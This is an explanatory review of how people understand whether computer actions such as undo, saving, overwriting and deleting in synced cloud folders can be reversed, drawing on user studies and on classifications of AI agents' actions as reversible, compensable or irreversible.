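# How users perceive the reversibility of computer actions

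## What does it mean for a computer action to be reversible?

A computer action is reversible when the person concerned can return things to their earlier state. When people delete, send, overwrite or pay for something on a computer, they can seldom tell from the command's name whether the action is reversible. The verb "delete", for example, covers at least five quite different cases.

Someone who deletes a word from a document can normally restore it exactly with the undo command, for as long as the program keeps its history of edits. A user can also restore a file from the trash for a time, because the system hides the file instead of destroying it. Software designers call this soft deletion. Google Drive deletes a trashed file "forever" after 30 days, or sooner if the user empties the trash.

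Deleting a file from a shared cloud folder can affect other people. When the owner of a Google Drive file puts it in the trash, everyone else with access can still open it, and according to Google they lose it only when the owner deletes it permanently. When a collaborator who does not own the file removes it, the others keep it, even if the collaborator then empties the trash.

Messages are harder to take back because a copy has already gone to someone else's device. The messaging app Signal lets a sender delete a message for the whole chat within 24 hours, according to its help page *Delete for everyone*. Signal promises only a best effort, though. Replies that quote the message remain, and a recipient who has read the message still knows what was in it.

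In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, the *DROP DATABASE* command deletes the directory that holds the data. Its manual page includes the warning that the command "cannot be undone". An administrator can rebuild the database only from a backup, and only as it was when the backup was made.

### Restoration, compensation and irreversible effects

A computer action can be reversed in two ways. Exact restoration returns the affected state to what it was before the action, as when a user brings back a deleted word. Compensation is a second action that offsets the first without erasing it, such as a refund. Effects that allow neither, such as the loss of the only copy of a file, are irreversible.

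*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) drew most of this distinction for database systems, sorting their actions by what must happen to them when a piece of work fails halfway. Operations on temporary files are "unprotected" and need no undoing. Ordinary database operations are "protected", meaning that the system can and must undo them. Operations on physical devices, such as dispensing cash, are "real", and the system cannot undo them. Committing a piece of work, which makes its results permanent, is also a real action, so a mistake discovered later requires a further, compensating transaction. If an employer has underpaid someone, for example, it makes a second payment for the difference. Gray noted that accountants also never alter the books, but enter a correction instead.

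In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) applied compensation to long jobs that would otherwise tie up a database until they ended. They split each job into a sequence of smaller transactions, with a guarantee that either all of them finish or compensating transactions amend the part already done. The effects that remain after compensation vary. In an example from the software-design site Enterprise Integration Patterns, reversing a bank transfer leaves two transfers on record, the mistaken one and another that offsets it. In Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for developers of cloud software, cancelling a flight may bring less than a full refund.

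Researchers have since applied these categories to AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to take actions through tools, such as editing files or sending email. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that labels each of an agent's actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible, partly to keep users from believing that a rollback button can undo everything. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) examines what happens when a user changes the request while an agent is working, and adds a class for actions that need no undoing.

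| Afterwards | Yang and colleagues | Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing needs undoing | No separate class | Idempotent: reading a file, querying a database |
| Exact restoration | Reversible: clearing a draft text field | Reversible: creating a file, setting a flag |
| Compensation | Compensatable: a cancellation message after a mistaken notification | Compensable: a correction after an email, cancelling a ticket for a fee |
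| Neither | Irreversible: deleting account archives, completing a financial settlement | Irreversible: a settled payment, unique data deleted without a backup |

Zhai and colleagues define two of their classes algebraically. An action *a* is reversible if there is a second action *a*⁻¹ such that exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) = id, where exec(*a*) is the change that *a* makes to the world and id is no change. Doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ therefore leaves the world as it was. An action is idempotent if exec(*a*) ∘ exec(*a*) = exec(*a*), so that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The idempotent class is meant to cover actions that do not modify the world, but its equation also admits some that do. For example, overwriting a file with a fixed text satisfies the equation but destroys the old contents.

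Whether an action can be reversed depends on the state in which it happens, which can't be determined from a tool's name. Setting a flag and then unsetting it restores the original state only if the flag was unset to begin with. Creating a file reverses a deletion only if someone still has the deleted file's contents.

Still, the classes are useful for describing what happens when a user changes the request midway. An agent can exactly undo any reversible step that no longer fits. It incurs some penalty for each compensable step that conflicts with the new request, and after a conflicting irreversible step it cannot fully satisfy the user. Zhai and colleagues stress that a better planner would not remove this limit, because it comes from what the agent has already done.

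The categories of particular actions are less settled than the table suggests. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because a correction can follow. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of about a million tool calls, uses an email to a customer as its example of an *irreversible* action. (Such actions appeared to make up 0.8% of the total, as classified by Anthropic's own Claude model.) Waghmare and Sufi, who sort agent actions into five classes in *Can You Undo It?* (2026), also treat delivering content to outsiders as irreversible. All of these researchers would presumably agree on how email works, but they differ on whether a correction is good enough. That depends on the message, since a correction is probably enough for a wrong meeting time but probably not for a list of salaries.

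Reversibility can also come in degrees. Classical planning research classed an action as either reversible or not, depending on whether some sequence of further actions restored the initial state. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for such a sequence before an agent acts. The program gives each recovery step a score between 0 and 1, and the whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step. For example, steps scored 0.95, 0.9 and 0 yield 0. The scores come from people who annotate the tools by hand, so a high score is a hypothesis that recovery would work. A high score also doesn't mean the action is safe. A hospital could perfectly restore a deleted medication list within the hour, but a patient could have missed a dose in the meantime.

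### What recovery depends on

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or agent restoring it must already have the authority to do so without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. In practice, the recovery window (the period during which an undo is possible) must also be open, and restoration must not destroy work that people have done since.

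Gray used the story of Theseus to explain why undoing actions requires a record of them. Theseus unrolled a ball of string on his way into the Labyrinth and followed it back out. The string was an undo log for his walk, but it did not cover his killing of the Minotaur, which could not be undone. Hansel and Gretel left a trail of breadcrumbs as their log, but a bird ate it, and Gray concluded that such records should be kept on something more durable.

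A record of an earlier state lets users reverse an action only if they have permission to restore that state. An audit log can show an employee exactly what a document contained last week, even if the employee has no permission to change it back. An administrator who has that permission can reverse the change, but the employee can't unless the administrator agrees to help. Reversibility can also depend on a recovery window. A Signal user, for example, loses the option to delete a message for everyone 24 hours after sending it.

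Work done after an action is easier to overlook, and undoing the action can erase it. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on four small text files. An agent edited each file, a second writer then changed a different paragraph, and a recovery procedure tried to remove the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the second writer's change in all four files. A three-way merge, which uses the saved copy to identify the agent's edit and removes only that edit, kept the second writer's change. When both edits touched the same line, the merge left the file as it was.

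In one database example, the agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and dropping the table to undo the agent's work erased the row as well. The database looked just as it had before the agent began, so the recovery would seem perfect to anyone comparing the two states. Waghmare and Sufi chose artificial files and tables to test particular claims, so their results show that restoration can destroy later work but not how often it does. Microsoft also warns cloud developers that simply restoring the original state can overwrite other people's changes.

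A backup doesn't help with the last condition. If a company removes a confidential document from its public website and restores the old page exactly, a competitor who downloaded the document still has it. The same problem can arise with outsiders who aren't hostile. If a colleague books a train based on a wrong date in a calendar, correcting the calendar doesn't cancel the ticket.

### "Can I get it back?" and "is it gone for everyone?"

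The competitor with the download raises the question of secure erasure, which means putting data beyond anyone's reach. People easily confuse this with recoverability, which is whether a particular person can get the data back. Others may still be able to read a deleted file whether or not its owner can recover it. While a shared Drive file is in its owner's trash, the owner can restore it and collaborators can still read it. If a collaborator has downloaded a copy and the owner then permanently deletes the file, the owner may be unable to get it back even though the collaborator can still read the copy.

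People may care about whether they can get a deleted file back or whether it is really gone, depending on their situation. A student who has deleted a thesis by mistake would be glad to find a forgotten copy on a server, while someone selling an old laptop would not want one left on the disk. Research on deletion often concerns the seller's problem. *ExD* (2023), a paper on explaining deletion to users, sums up earlier studies as finding that people generally do not realise that nominal deletion leaves data behind. This finding is about erasure, and does not show how well the same people can predict whether they could restore a file themselves. A survey that asks only whether a file is "permanently deleted" could be measuring beliefs about either erasure or recovery.

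### Two ways of being wrong

People predict what an action will do from a mental model, their idea of how a system behaves. Someone who has learned on a desktop computer that deleted files go to the trash may expect the same of every delete command, including the PostgreSQL command, which has no trash. This is overestimating reversibility, or believing that an action can be undone when it cannot. The likely result is harm that nobody can undo, such as losing the only copy of some data or sending a message to the wrong person. People who count on a trash folder may also be less likely to make backups.

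Underestimating reversibility is the opposite mistake, believing that an action is final when it can be undone. Its effects are harder to see. A person may hesitate over a harmless step, keep files that nobody needs, or give up on a lost document that will stay in the trash for another week. Some indirect evidence suggests that people keep unneeded files for this reason. *Deletion Considered Harmful* (2025) reviews research which found that the risk of losing something valuable inhibits people from pruning their collections. But it also describes the effort of judging what will be useful later, which would put people off deleting even if they knew all about the trash. In the laptop seller's case, wrongly believing that the deletion was final also exposes the data to the buyer.

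When an AI agent acts for a user, the user judges whether an action can be reversed, but the agent carries it out. An approval prompt lets the user allow or deny an action before the agent takes it. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requires the user to approve each action. A user who overestimates how reversible an action is may allow one they should have refused, expecting to undo it later. A user who underestimates it may refuse useful work or closely check steps that need little attention. Permissions make reversibility harder to judge, since an agent may be allowed to delete a record but not to restore it.

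### Checking a belief against the system

Researchers can't identify either mistake from behaviour alone. A person who clicks "delete" without pausing may expect the trash to keep the file, or may know that it won't and not care. Nor can researchers infer a mistake from a preference for confirmation boxes, because people might want them for reversible actions too. To find a mistake, a researcher has to ask what the person believes and separately establish what the system does.

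Establishing what the system does takes work. If a survey asks whether text typed into a web page survives when the user closes the tab, "yes" and "no" are both correct, depending on details that the question leaves out. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by closing and reopening tabs that contained unsaved drafts. When the draft was in a plain text box, Chromium 158 and Firefox 160 restored the exact text, but Safari 18.5 restored nothing. When it was in a rich-text editor, none of the three browsers restored it. When the page itself saved the draft locally after every keystroke, the text returned in all three. Waghmare and Sufi drove the browsers by different methods, so the contrast with Safari may not be due to the browser alone.

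Documentation does not always make clear whether an action is reversible, either. Google's help page for Drive says that files in the trash are "deleted forever" after 30 days, but a few lines later it says that users may be able to recover files that have been deleted forever. A respondent who answers "maybe" when asked whether this deletion is reversible is therefore consistent with the page.

A fair test therefore has to specify who is trying to recover the item, by what route and how soon, and whether compensating for an action counts as reversing it. Someone who says that an email can be taken back, for example, may be thinking of an apology. Scoring should also distinguish respondents who wrongly think a command can be reversed from those who wrongly think it can't, because the difference matters a great deal. If 30% of respondents are wrong about a command, the percentage of correct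 answers doesn't show which mistake they made.

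## What do people expect undo to do, and do they know when saving or overwriting is final?

Undo is a command that returns a document to an earlier state, usually the one before the user's last edit. The word can mean either the user's intention to get back to a past situation or a system function that performs one particular operation. *Reflections on Undo*, by Mancini, Dix and Levialdi, takes this distinction from earlier work by Abowd and Dix. People can often carry out the intention without the function, for example by deleting a mistyped letter, and the function doesn't always do what the user intended.

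### How undo works

A program with undo keeps a record of the user's commands, called the command history. In 1984 Archer, Conway and Schneider described such programs using two further lists. One holds the commands currently in effect, and the other holds those that the user has undone and could still redo. Mancini and colleagues give the example of someone who types two words, then presses undo and redo:

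| User's action | Commands in effect | Available to redo | Text on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type "hi" | Type "hi" | None | hi |
| Type "everybody" | Type "hi", type "everybody" | None | hi everybody |
| Undo | Type "hi" | Type "everybody" | hi |
| Redo | Type "hi", type "everybody" | None | hi everybody |

Programs with single-step undo can reverse only the latest command. In some of them, pressing undo a second time reverses the first undo, so the user switches between two states. Multi-level undo goes further back, as in Microsoft Word 6, which let users undo up to 100 commands.

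Most programs with multi-level undo empty the redo list as soon as the user makes a new edit. In *Alas I am Undone*, Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996) imagine a Word 6 user who scrolls too far down the undo menu and ends up with a blank page. Redo would bring everything back, but the user accidentally hits the space bar first. The space counts as a new edit, so Word discards the redo list, which can hold up to 100 commands.

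### Linear and selective undo

Almost all programs use linear undo, in which the user can't undo an earlier action without also undoing everything that came after it. Vratislav (2008), in *Cascading undo control*, describes a writer who makes a paragraph bold, inserts a table, types a second paragraph and adds a picture. If the writer then uses undo to get rid of the bold type, the table, the second paragraph and the picture go too. (The writer could of course just switch the bold type off, which is the intention without the function.)

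Selective undo lets the user undo one earlier action and keep the rest. Designers have proposed several ways to handle later actions that built on the undone one. In the script model, the program behaves as if the chosen action had never happened, so undoing Aᵢ in the sequence A₁ to Aₙ leaves the result of performing only A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁, Aᵢ₊₁, …, Aₙ. In the inverse model, the program performs the opposite of the chosen action at the end of the history. *Modeling Dependencies for Cascading Selective Undo*, by Cass and Fernandes, proposes cascading undo, which also undoes any later actions that depend on the chosen one.

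Suppose someone draws a black star, colours it red, copies it, draws a circle elsewhere on the page, and then wants to undo the colouring.

| Model | What the program does | What is left on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Undoes the circle, the copying and the colouring | One black star |
| Script | Repeats everything except the colouring | Two black stars and the circle |
| Inverse | Turns the original star black again | A black star, a red star and the circle |
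| Cascading | Undoes the colouring and the copying | One black star and the circle |

Cascading undo gives this result only if the program treats the copying as dependent on the colouring. If a designer made the copy depend only on there being a star to copy, the second star would remain. The case for cascading is stronger in Cass and Fernandes's example, in which a programmer creates a class "Car" and then gives it a method "fillTank". If the programmer undoes the creation of the class, the method has nothing to belong to, so cascading undo removes the method as well.

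In *Selective Undo Support for Painting Applications* (2015), Myers, Lai and colleagues gave a very similar example to nine frequent Photoshop users, five students and four professionals. They asked what should happen to copies of a star if the user undid the creation of the original. All nine said the copies should stay, as in the inverse model. When asked about undoing a colour change made before the copying, eight expected the copies to change colour too, as in the script model. When the interviewers pointed out the inconsistency, most participants said their preference would depend on the situation.

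Cass, Fernandes and Polidore (2006) compared people's expectations with linear, script and cascading undo. When participants had to undo something without guidance, they tended to take account of dependencies between actions, and they preferred this aspect of cascading undo to the other two models. So linear undo may be widespread without being what people would choose. But the finding is for one application, and it doesn't fit the Photoshop users very well, since a cascade from the original star could delete the copies that all nine wanted to keep. This may be because a copied star still makes sense without the original, whereas a method needs its class.

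Both studies asked what undo *should* do. Neither shows how often people are wrong about what undo does in a program they use. Photoshop had no selective undo command of this kind, so the interviews could not test whether people misunderstood it. Myers and colleagues do mention earlier user studies in which people could predict and understand what selective undo would do in drawing programs.

### Can people predict the undo command they have?

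The best-known evidence is a University of York technical report by Wright, Monk and Harrison (1992), which found that users of Word 5.1 could not always predict what undo would do. Dix and colleagues attribute this to how Word grouped actions. It treated a short run of uninterrupted typing as one action, and did the same with most changes made through a dialogue box, so users had to guess how much undo would reverse. Mancini and colleagues add that these users were experienced. Neither account gives the number of participants or how often they were wrong, so the finding does not establish how common the problem was.

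There was a good reason for grouping typed characters, though. Earlier versions of Word treated each character as a separate action. Someone who accidentally typed over a selected passage had usually typed several letters before noticing, and single-step undo could remove only the last one. The old rule was easier to predict but much worse for recovering text. Users of Word 5.1 still found undo useful, according to Dix and colleagues, perhaps because it so often did the right thing.

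It can also be unclear which action was the last one. Mancini, Dix and Levialdi (1997), in *Dealing with Undo*, ask what should happen when a user types a word, scrolls and then presses undo. For the user, the last action was scrolling, but for the program it may be the typing, because scrolling doesn't change the document. Undo in Word 5.1 skipped scrolling and switches from the normal view to the page view, but switching to the outline view disabled undo altogether. Someone who deleted a paragraph and switched to the outline view before noticing could no longer undo the deletion, and had no reason to expect this from using the other views. Word 6 fixed this problem.

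In a shared document, the last action may be someone else's. Users of SageMathCloud (2016), an online workspace for mathematics, could at one time delete what a colleague had just typed by pressing undo. The developers changed undo to reverse only the user's own changes from the current session. Prakash and Knister also designed undo around each person's own edits in *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems*. But in Seifried and Rendl's preliminary study for a large interactive whiteboard, users expected undo to apply to a region of the board, rather than to their own actions or everyone's.

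Wrongly predicting what undo will do often does little harm, because the user can see the result and press redo. Apple's *Undo and redo*, a page of advice for designers, assumes that people will press undo several times until something changes, without necessarily remembering which action will be undone next. The risk is greater when the user can't see the result. Gruber (2020) quotes the developer Brent Simmons, who tried two Mac apps and preferred the one where undo was unavailable to the one where it was available but had no visible effect. A user who finds no undo command at least knows to look for another way to reverse the action.

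### Why applications disagree

Mancini and colleagues argue that users are confused partly because there is no common definition of undo for them to learn. For example, someone who types "hi", then "everybody", and presses undo twice will see both words again if the program flips between two states, but a blank page if it steps backwards through the history. Either behaviour could reasonably be called "undo the last action", depending on whether an undo counts as an action.

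No program could settle the question by treating undo like every other command. The obvious rule would be that undo cancels whatever came before it, including another undo. In symbols, for every ordinary command *c*,

*c* · undo ∼ null, and undo · undo ∼ null,

where the dot means "followed by", null means doing nothing, and ∼ means having the same effect in every situation. Mancini and colleagues show that this rule is impossible for any realistic program:

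1. Start in some state *s*₀. Command *a* would lead to state *s*ₐ, and command *b* to state *s*_b.
2. Pressing undo after either command returns the program to *s*₀.
3. Pressing undo once more must cancel the first undo. After *a* it must lead back to *s*ₐ, and after *b* it must lead back to *s*_b.
4. But in both cases the user pressed undo in the same state, *s*₀, so the result must be the same. Therefore *s*ₐ = *s*_b.

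Since *a* and *b* could be any commands, all commands would have to do the same thing, and the program could have at most two states.

Users of programs that flip between two states may object that their undo does follow the rule. It restores the visible document, but the program's full state also includes the history it needs for undoing, which differs after *a* and after *b* even when the page looks the same. Designers therefore have to give something up. The text editor GNU Emacs, for instance, adds each undo to the history as a further action, so users can get back to any earlier state, including ones they have undone, but Mancini and colleagues comment that no amount of experimenting seems to reveal the rule.

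The proof shows why a perfectly uniform undo is unavailable, but designers could still all settle on the same compromise. To a large extent they have, since Mancini and colleagues already describe one form of multi-level undo and redo as common in the newer systems of their time. Applications still differ mostly in how they group actions and what the history covers, and these differences are hard for users to see. In a class exercise from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Errors and User Control* (2011), students experiment with several text boxes in a browser to find out how many separate undo histories there are and how the browser divides up the edits.

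### The clipboard

Undo may not restore the clipboard, which holds whatever the user last cut or copied. Salon's *Undo me!* (2000) describes copying a whole paragraph in Microsoft Word, cutting its last sentence, undoing the cut, and then pasting. The columnist expected to paste the paragraph but got only the sentence, because the cut had replaced the paragraph on the clipboard and undo restored only the document.

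Nothing is lost in that case, because the paragraph is still in the document. But suppose a writer had *cut* the paragraph to move it, then cut a sentence by mistake before pasting. Undo restores the sentence, so the mistake seems to be fixed. However, the clipboard now holds the sentence, and the paragraph is in neither the clipboard nor the document. The writer can recover it only if the program has multi-level undo and they notice in time to step back to before the first cut.

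Thimbleby (1991), in *Clipboard/Undo Problems Avoided by Named Groups and Their Generalization*, used the Macintosh clipboard to argue that undo helps only if users know they have made a mistake and the mistake can be undone. The standard Macintosh undo worked as designed, but because of the clipboard, users could be unaware of their mistake. The writer who lost a paragraph overestimated reversibility by assuming that undo had restored everything because it had restored the page.

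Designers have dealt with this in different ways. In *Undo/Redo questions*, Malcolm (2003) asked a usability mailing list whether undo in a new editor should also restore the clipboard, and leaned towards yes. Apple's file manager, the Finder, doesn't let users cut files. Unsung's *Windows does it better, pt. 3* says this is probably because a moment of inattention can turn a cut into a deletion.

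### Saving over a file

An undo history normally covers changes to an open document, while saving changes the file on the disk. In the versions of Word that Dix and colleagues discuss, undo could not reverse a save, so users needed something like a backup to recover the old file. A user can abandon unsaved changes by closing the document without saving or by choosing a "revert" command, which restores the last saved version. After a save, "revert" restores the newly saved version instead of the earlier one.

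Even so, a save is not always final. As long as the document stays open and its history survives the save, the user can undo the edits and save again to restore the old text on disk. Closing the document often removes this option. Myers and colleagues describe how Photoshop's history kept 20 steps by default and was lost when the file was closed. Their interviewees knew that it was limited. "If you rely on history, you're asking to get burned by it", one said. Before trying an idea, participants often duplicated a layer of the picture or saved a copy of the whole file. Some also hid layers they no longer wanted because deleting them felt "too permanent".

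These people used Photoshop frequently and seem to have understood its limits fairly well. But none of them had heard of an optional setting that keeps undone steps in the history after new edits. So they may have been right about the standard settings but underestimated what the program could keep.

Replacing a file with another of the same name is more dangerous than an ordinary save. Suppose someone writes a new letter, saves it as "report", and agrees to replace the existing file. The letter's undo history contains only edits to the letter, so undoing all of them would produce a blank page, and the old report would still be missing. It could be recovered only from a copy kept elsewhere. A user who has often rescued an overwritten document by undoing and saving again could easily expect the same to work here.

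Autosave protects people from losing work in a crash, but it can also overwrite a file before the user has decided to keep the changes. Someone who opens last year's invoice as a template may alter the original before giving the new one its own name. In older programs, they could reliably discard those edits by closing the document without saving, but with autosave, closing the document no longer discards them.

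Version history can make up for this. *IRIS* (2026), a paper on tools for reviewing how a document was written, contrasts undo and redo, which move between states close together in time, with Google Docs, which tracks versions over a document's whole lifetime. An automatic save with a version history is therefore easier to reverse than a deliberate save without one. But the user has to know that the history exists and be able to find the right version in it. Restoring that whole version can also remove good work done since, as in Waghmare and Sufi's tests with text files.

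Small overwrites can be hard to reverse because the user doesn't notice them. Salon describes a user of the accounting program Quicken who accidentally changed the year of a credit card charge from 1999 to 1909. Quicken had no undo, and the user spent several hours working out why a transaction had vanished while the register still balanced. Correcting the date would have taken seconds if the user had known where the error was.

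AI agents can also overwrite users' work. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using an AI system for mathematical discovery, one participant said that asking the agent to update a single function sometimes "destroys the rest of the evaluation code". Another wanted a tree of the modifications and a more efficient way to restore previous versions. It is unclear from these comments whether the two participants had misjudged what they could already recover.

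### Do people know that saving can be final?

According to UC Irvine's *UNDO*, a page of interface design guidelines, users easily understand that actions with external effects, such as sending an email, cannot be undone, but find it difficult to understand that the same is true of some actions with only local effects, such as saving or overwriting a document.

The claim is plausible, because a saved document stays open in a program where undo has reversed nearly everything else, whereas an email has visibly gone to another person. But the page gives no data and cites no study. Dix and colleagues take almost the opposite view, remarking that only a novice would be surprised that undo can't reverse a save, but they offer no data either. Both could be right if beginners are confused and most people soon learn, perhaps by losing a file.

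The guideline is also based on the assumption that overwriting a document is final, which version history has made untrue for many documents. Last week's text in Google Docs may still be recoverable, so a person who assumes it is gone may be underestimating reversibility.

It is hard to find a study that measures whether people understand autosave, version history or the replacement of a file with the same name. Research on document histories mostly covers how people use old versions and what tools they would like.

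## Do people know what happens to a file they delete?

Deleting a file on a personal computer usually just moves it to the trash, which Windows calls the Recycle Bin. When the user empties the trash, the system discards its record of where the file is on the disk and marks the space as free. The contents normally stay there until the system needs the space for something else.

| Stage | Can the user get the file back? | Are the contents still on the disk? |
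|---|---|---|
| File in the trash | Yes, exactly as it was | Yes |
| Trash emptied, space marked free | Perhaps, with recovery software | Usually, for a time |
| New data in part of the space | Perhaps some of it | In part |
| New data in all of the space | Only from a backup or another copy | No |

Recovery software searches the free space for the remains of deleted files. Saving anything else to the disk, even the recovery program, could overwrite those remains, so someone who wants a file back should stop using the disk. Most laptops now have solid-state drives. The operating system sends the drive a list of the space that has become free, and the drive may clear that space so that it can write there faster later. Emptying the trash can therefore leave a file recoverable for months on an old hard disk but only briefly on a newer laptop.

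Some deletions skip the trash. The commands *rm* on Linux and macOS and *del* on Windows remove a file immediately, whether a person or an AI agent runs them. *rm* normally gives no warning. Windows also normally skips the Recycle Bin for files on a network drive, but it first prompts the user to confirm the permanent deletion. The organisation that runs the network drive may keep backups, but the user needs an administrator's help to recover a file from them.

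### Deleting from a synced folder

A service such as Dropbox keeps a copy of a folder on each of a person's devices and another on its own servers. When the person changes the folder on one device, the service makes the same change everywhere else. If they delete a file from their laptop, it also disappears from their other devices and from the main folder online.

People who are trying to free up space on one device may not want this. In a thread on Dropbox's user forum, *How do I delete files from Dropbox without deleting them*, a reply explains what may have happened to a user's music. Deleting the music folder from Dropbox would have left the original alone if the user had copied it there, but if they had moved it, the folder in Dropbox was the original. The reply suggests restoring the folder from Dropbox's page of deleted files, letting it sync back to the computer, and then moving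 it out of Dropbox.

Users can recover deleted files only for a limited time. According to Redgate's *Deleting Files in the Cloud*, Dropbox and Box purge deleted files after 30 days. The limit is less predictable in ownCloud, software that organisations can use to run their own cloud storage. ownCloud's *Managing Deleted Files* explains that the system may permanently delete files in the trash to make room for new ones.

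Suppose someone leaves a job and clears the Dropbox folder from their work computer, expecting the files to remain online. If they don't set up Dropbox on a new computer for two months, they may discover the mistake only when it's too late to restore the files. A synced copy helps if a laptop breaks, but it's a poor backup against people's own deletions because those sync too.

Moving a file out of a synced folder has the same effect on other computers as deleting it. Marshall and Tang (2012), in *That syncing feeling*, surveyed 106 people about services for syncing and sharing files, and interviewed 19 of them. One participant had put a large file in Dropbox to use on another computer, then moved it out of the folder on the first computer to save space. When he got to the second computer, the file was gone from there too.

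### When one person deletes another's file

In a shared folder, the same mistake can remove other people's files. Marshall and Tang thought this was perhaps the most common misconception about shared copies. People tried to free up storage by deleting files from what they took to be their own copy of the folder, and when the folder synced, the files disappeared for everyone.

One participant's team lost a "significant pile of data" when a manager who thought she was cleaning up deleted a huge folder of his that nobody else was using. He had kept it in an obscure part of the shared storage, but he said those are the places people clean up.

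Another participant wanted a copy of a student's dissertation, so he dragged it from a shared Dropbox folder to his own computer. The file vanished from the folder, and he quickly dragged it back when he realised he might have taken it away from the rest of the dissertation committee. This mistake was easy to reverse because he saw the file disappear and still had it. In the other case, someone else deleted the owner's folder, and the owner might not have noticed for weeks. A recovery window that starts when a colleague deletes a file can run out before the owner notices.

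It isn't obvious what rule would suit people better. A participant who shared a folder of photos with her brother realized during the interview that he could delete photos from her computer, including ones she wanted to keep. She thought this was "a little bit weird". But she had once used the same feature to remove a draft from her relatives' computers after her sister objected to it. Letting each person control the files they had contributed would not have satisfied her either, since her brother could still have deleted his own photos from her disk.

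Unlike Dropbox, Google Docs at the time explained what deleting a shared document would do. Someone who tried to delete another person's document saw the question "Remove from my Documents list?", while an owner could choose between "Trash for everyone" and finding a new owner. One user correctly told Marshall and Tang that a document would stay if she didn't own it. The people interviewed were considerably more confused about deletion in Dropbox. The wording in Google Docs probably helped, but the service was also easier to understand because people edited a single online document instead of keeping copies on several computers.

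Experience doesn't necessarily correct these misunderstandings. In a later study, Tang, Brubaker and Marshall (2013), in *What Do You See In The Cloud?*, interviewed 22 users of Dropbox and Google Docs, including several who worked together. A designer, Dean, believed that the icons in his Dropbox folder were just links to files on Dropbox's servers, and he kept files there to save space on his ageing laptop. In fact the laptop held full copies. His main collaborator, James, always copied files out of the shared folder before editing them, so nothing happened between them to make Dean question his belief. Other participants did run into conflicts, but dealt with them by agreeing on file names or phoning each other, without finding out how the service worked. (Dean would be closer to the truth today, since several services can now leave only a placeholder on the computer until the user opens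 the file.)

These studies show that people have been wrong about which devices and which people a deletion would affect, but not that they wrongly expected to get the files back. Marshall and Tang don't report whether the team recovered the manager's "pile of data", or whether she had thought about recovery.

### What people think happens after they press "delete"

*If I press delete, it's gone* (Murillo, Kramm and colleagues, 2018) is the most detailed study of people's mental models of deletion, and it covers emails and social media posts. The researchers interviewed 22 people in Germany, none of whom worked in software. Each participant drew what they thought happened after they pressed "delete" and explained the drawing as they drew. They did this for online deletion in general, an email and a social media post. The interviewers then asked them to list the steps in order, and to say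 when the last one would happen and whether they or the provider could recover the item afterwards.

Four participants described deletion only in terms of what they could see in the user interface, such as checkboxes, the delete button and the trash. The researchers call this a UI-based view. These participants expected deletion to finish within seconds, and one said, "If I press delete, it's gone."

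The other 18 were "backend-aware", meaning they knew something also happened beyond the screen. They usually mentioned servers or "the cloud", often treating the two as the same. They tended to expect deletion to take longer than a few seconds, but couldn't say how long. One thought the provider moved deleted data to a second, "trash" server, but didn't know what happened to it after that.

For comparison, Murillo and colleagues held two focus groups with seven experts who worked on security and privacy at a major technology company and dealt with deletion in their daily jobs. The experts made the same drawings, discussed them, and agreed on six things that would help users protect their privacy. The researchers then counted how many of the 22 interviewees had mentioned each one.

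| What the experts thought users should know | Interviewees who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Something happens beyond the interface | 18 |
| Deletion takes time | 16 |
| Identical data may exist elsewhere, such as in backups | 7 |
| Other people may have copies | 7 |
| The service may keep what it has inferred from the data | 1 |
| The service may first remove the link between the data and the user | 1 |

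The count was generous because it included brief or inaccurate mentions, but some interviewees may have known things they didn't think to mention. The two views describe how elaborate people's explanations were, and Murillo and colleagues warn against reading them as a measure of accuracy.

People also held different beliefs about deletion for different kinds of data. At some point in the interviews, 14 of the 22 participants said that data was retained after deletion, and 14 said that it was gone, so at least six said both. For example, nine said that a deleted social media post was gone, but only three said this about email. A survey question about "deleted data" in general would not reveal such differences.

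### Does knowing that data remains mean expecting to get it back?

The experts' list is about privacy, so it shows what people know about erasing files rather than recovering them. Someone can be right about one and wrong about the other.

Researchers can't treat the proportion of people who think that deleted data is gone as the proportion who underestimate reversibility, because someone can be wrong about erasure and still be right that they can't recover the data. For example, suppose two people permanently delete an email from the trash. The first thinks that it no longer exists anywhere. The second knows that the provider may still have it on a backup server, and assumes that customer support will restore it on request. If the provider doesn't offer this, the second person makes the worse prediction about recovery despite understanding erasure better, while the first is right for the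 wrong reason.

Murillo and colleagues asked participants whether they could recover a deleted item, but their paper doesn't tally the answers, though it does report that seven participants said data was permanently deleted only once it had left the trash. Many participants thought that providers kept backups, but only two in the email scenario and one in the social media scenario thought the backups were meant to help users recover things. The others saw backups as part of the provider's business, and not necessarily something that users could access. This suggests that people who know about backups don't usually count on them for recovery, though a small interview study can't establish how common either belief is. Murillo and colleagues also caution that the results might have been different for cloud storage.

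*What Users Want From Cloud Deletion and the Information They Need* (Ramokapane, Such and Rashid, 2022) summarises two earlier studies of cloud storage. Ion and colleagues found that most users knew cloud deletion was not instant and permanent, and thought they could still recover files for some time. However, the 36 people they interviewed did not know how long providers kept deleted data. The other study compared generations, and its younger participants believed that deletion was instant and permanent. If a service has a trash folder, people who believe this underestimate how reversible deletion is.

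Knowing that a deleted file can be recovered "for some time" is useful on the day of the deletion, but much less useful three weeks later, when the person needs to know whether the limit is 14 days or 30. Neither finding shows whether people could tell if a particular file was still recoverable.

### Do people want their deletions to be reversible?

Whether people know what happens to a deleted file depends partly on why they delete it. For *I feel stupid I can't delete*, Ramokapane, Rashid and Such (2017) interviewed 26 cloud users about deleting files. Some wanted privacy, and others wanted to free up storage, reduce clutter or follow a workplace policy. They sometimes failed to delete files because of poor interfaces, a lack of information and incomplete mental models. Some coped by deleting only from certain devices, asking for help or switching to another provider.

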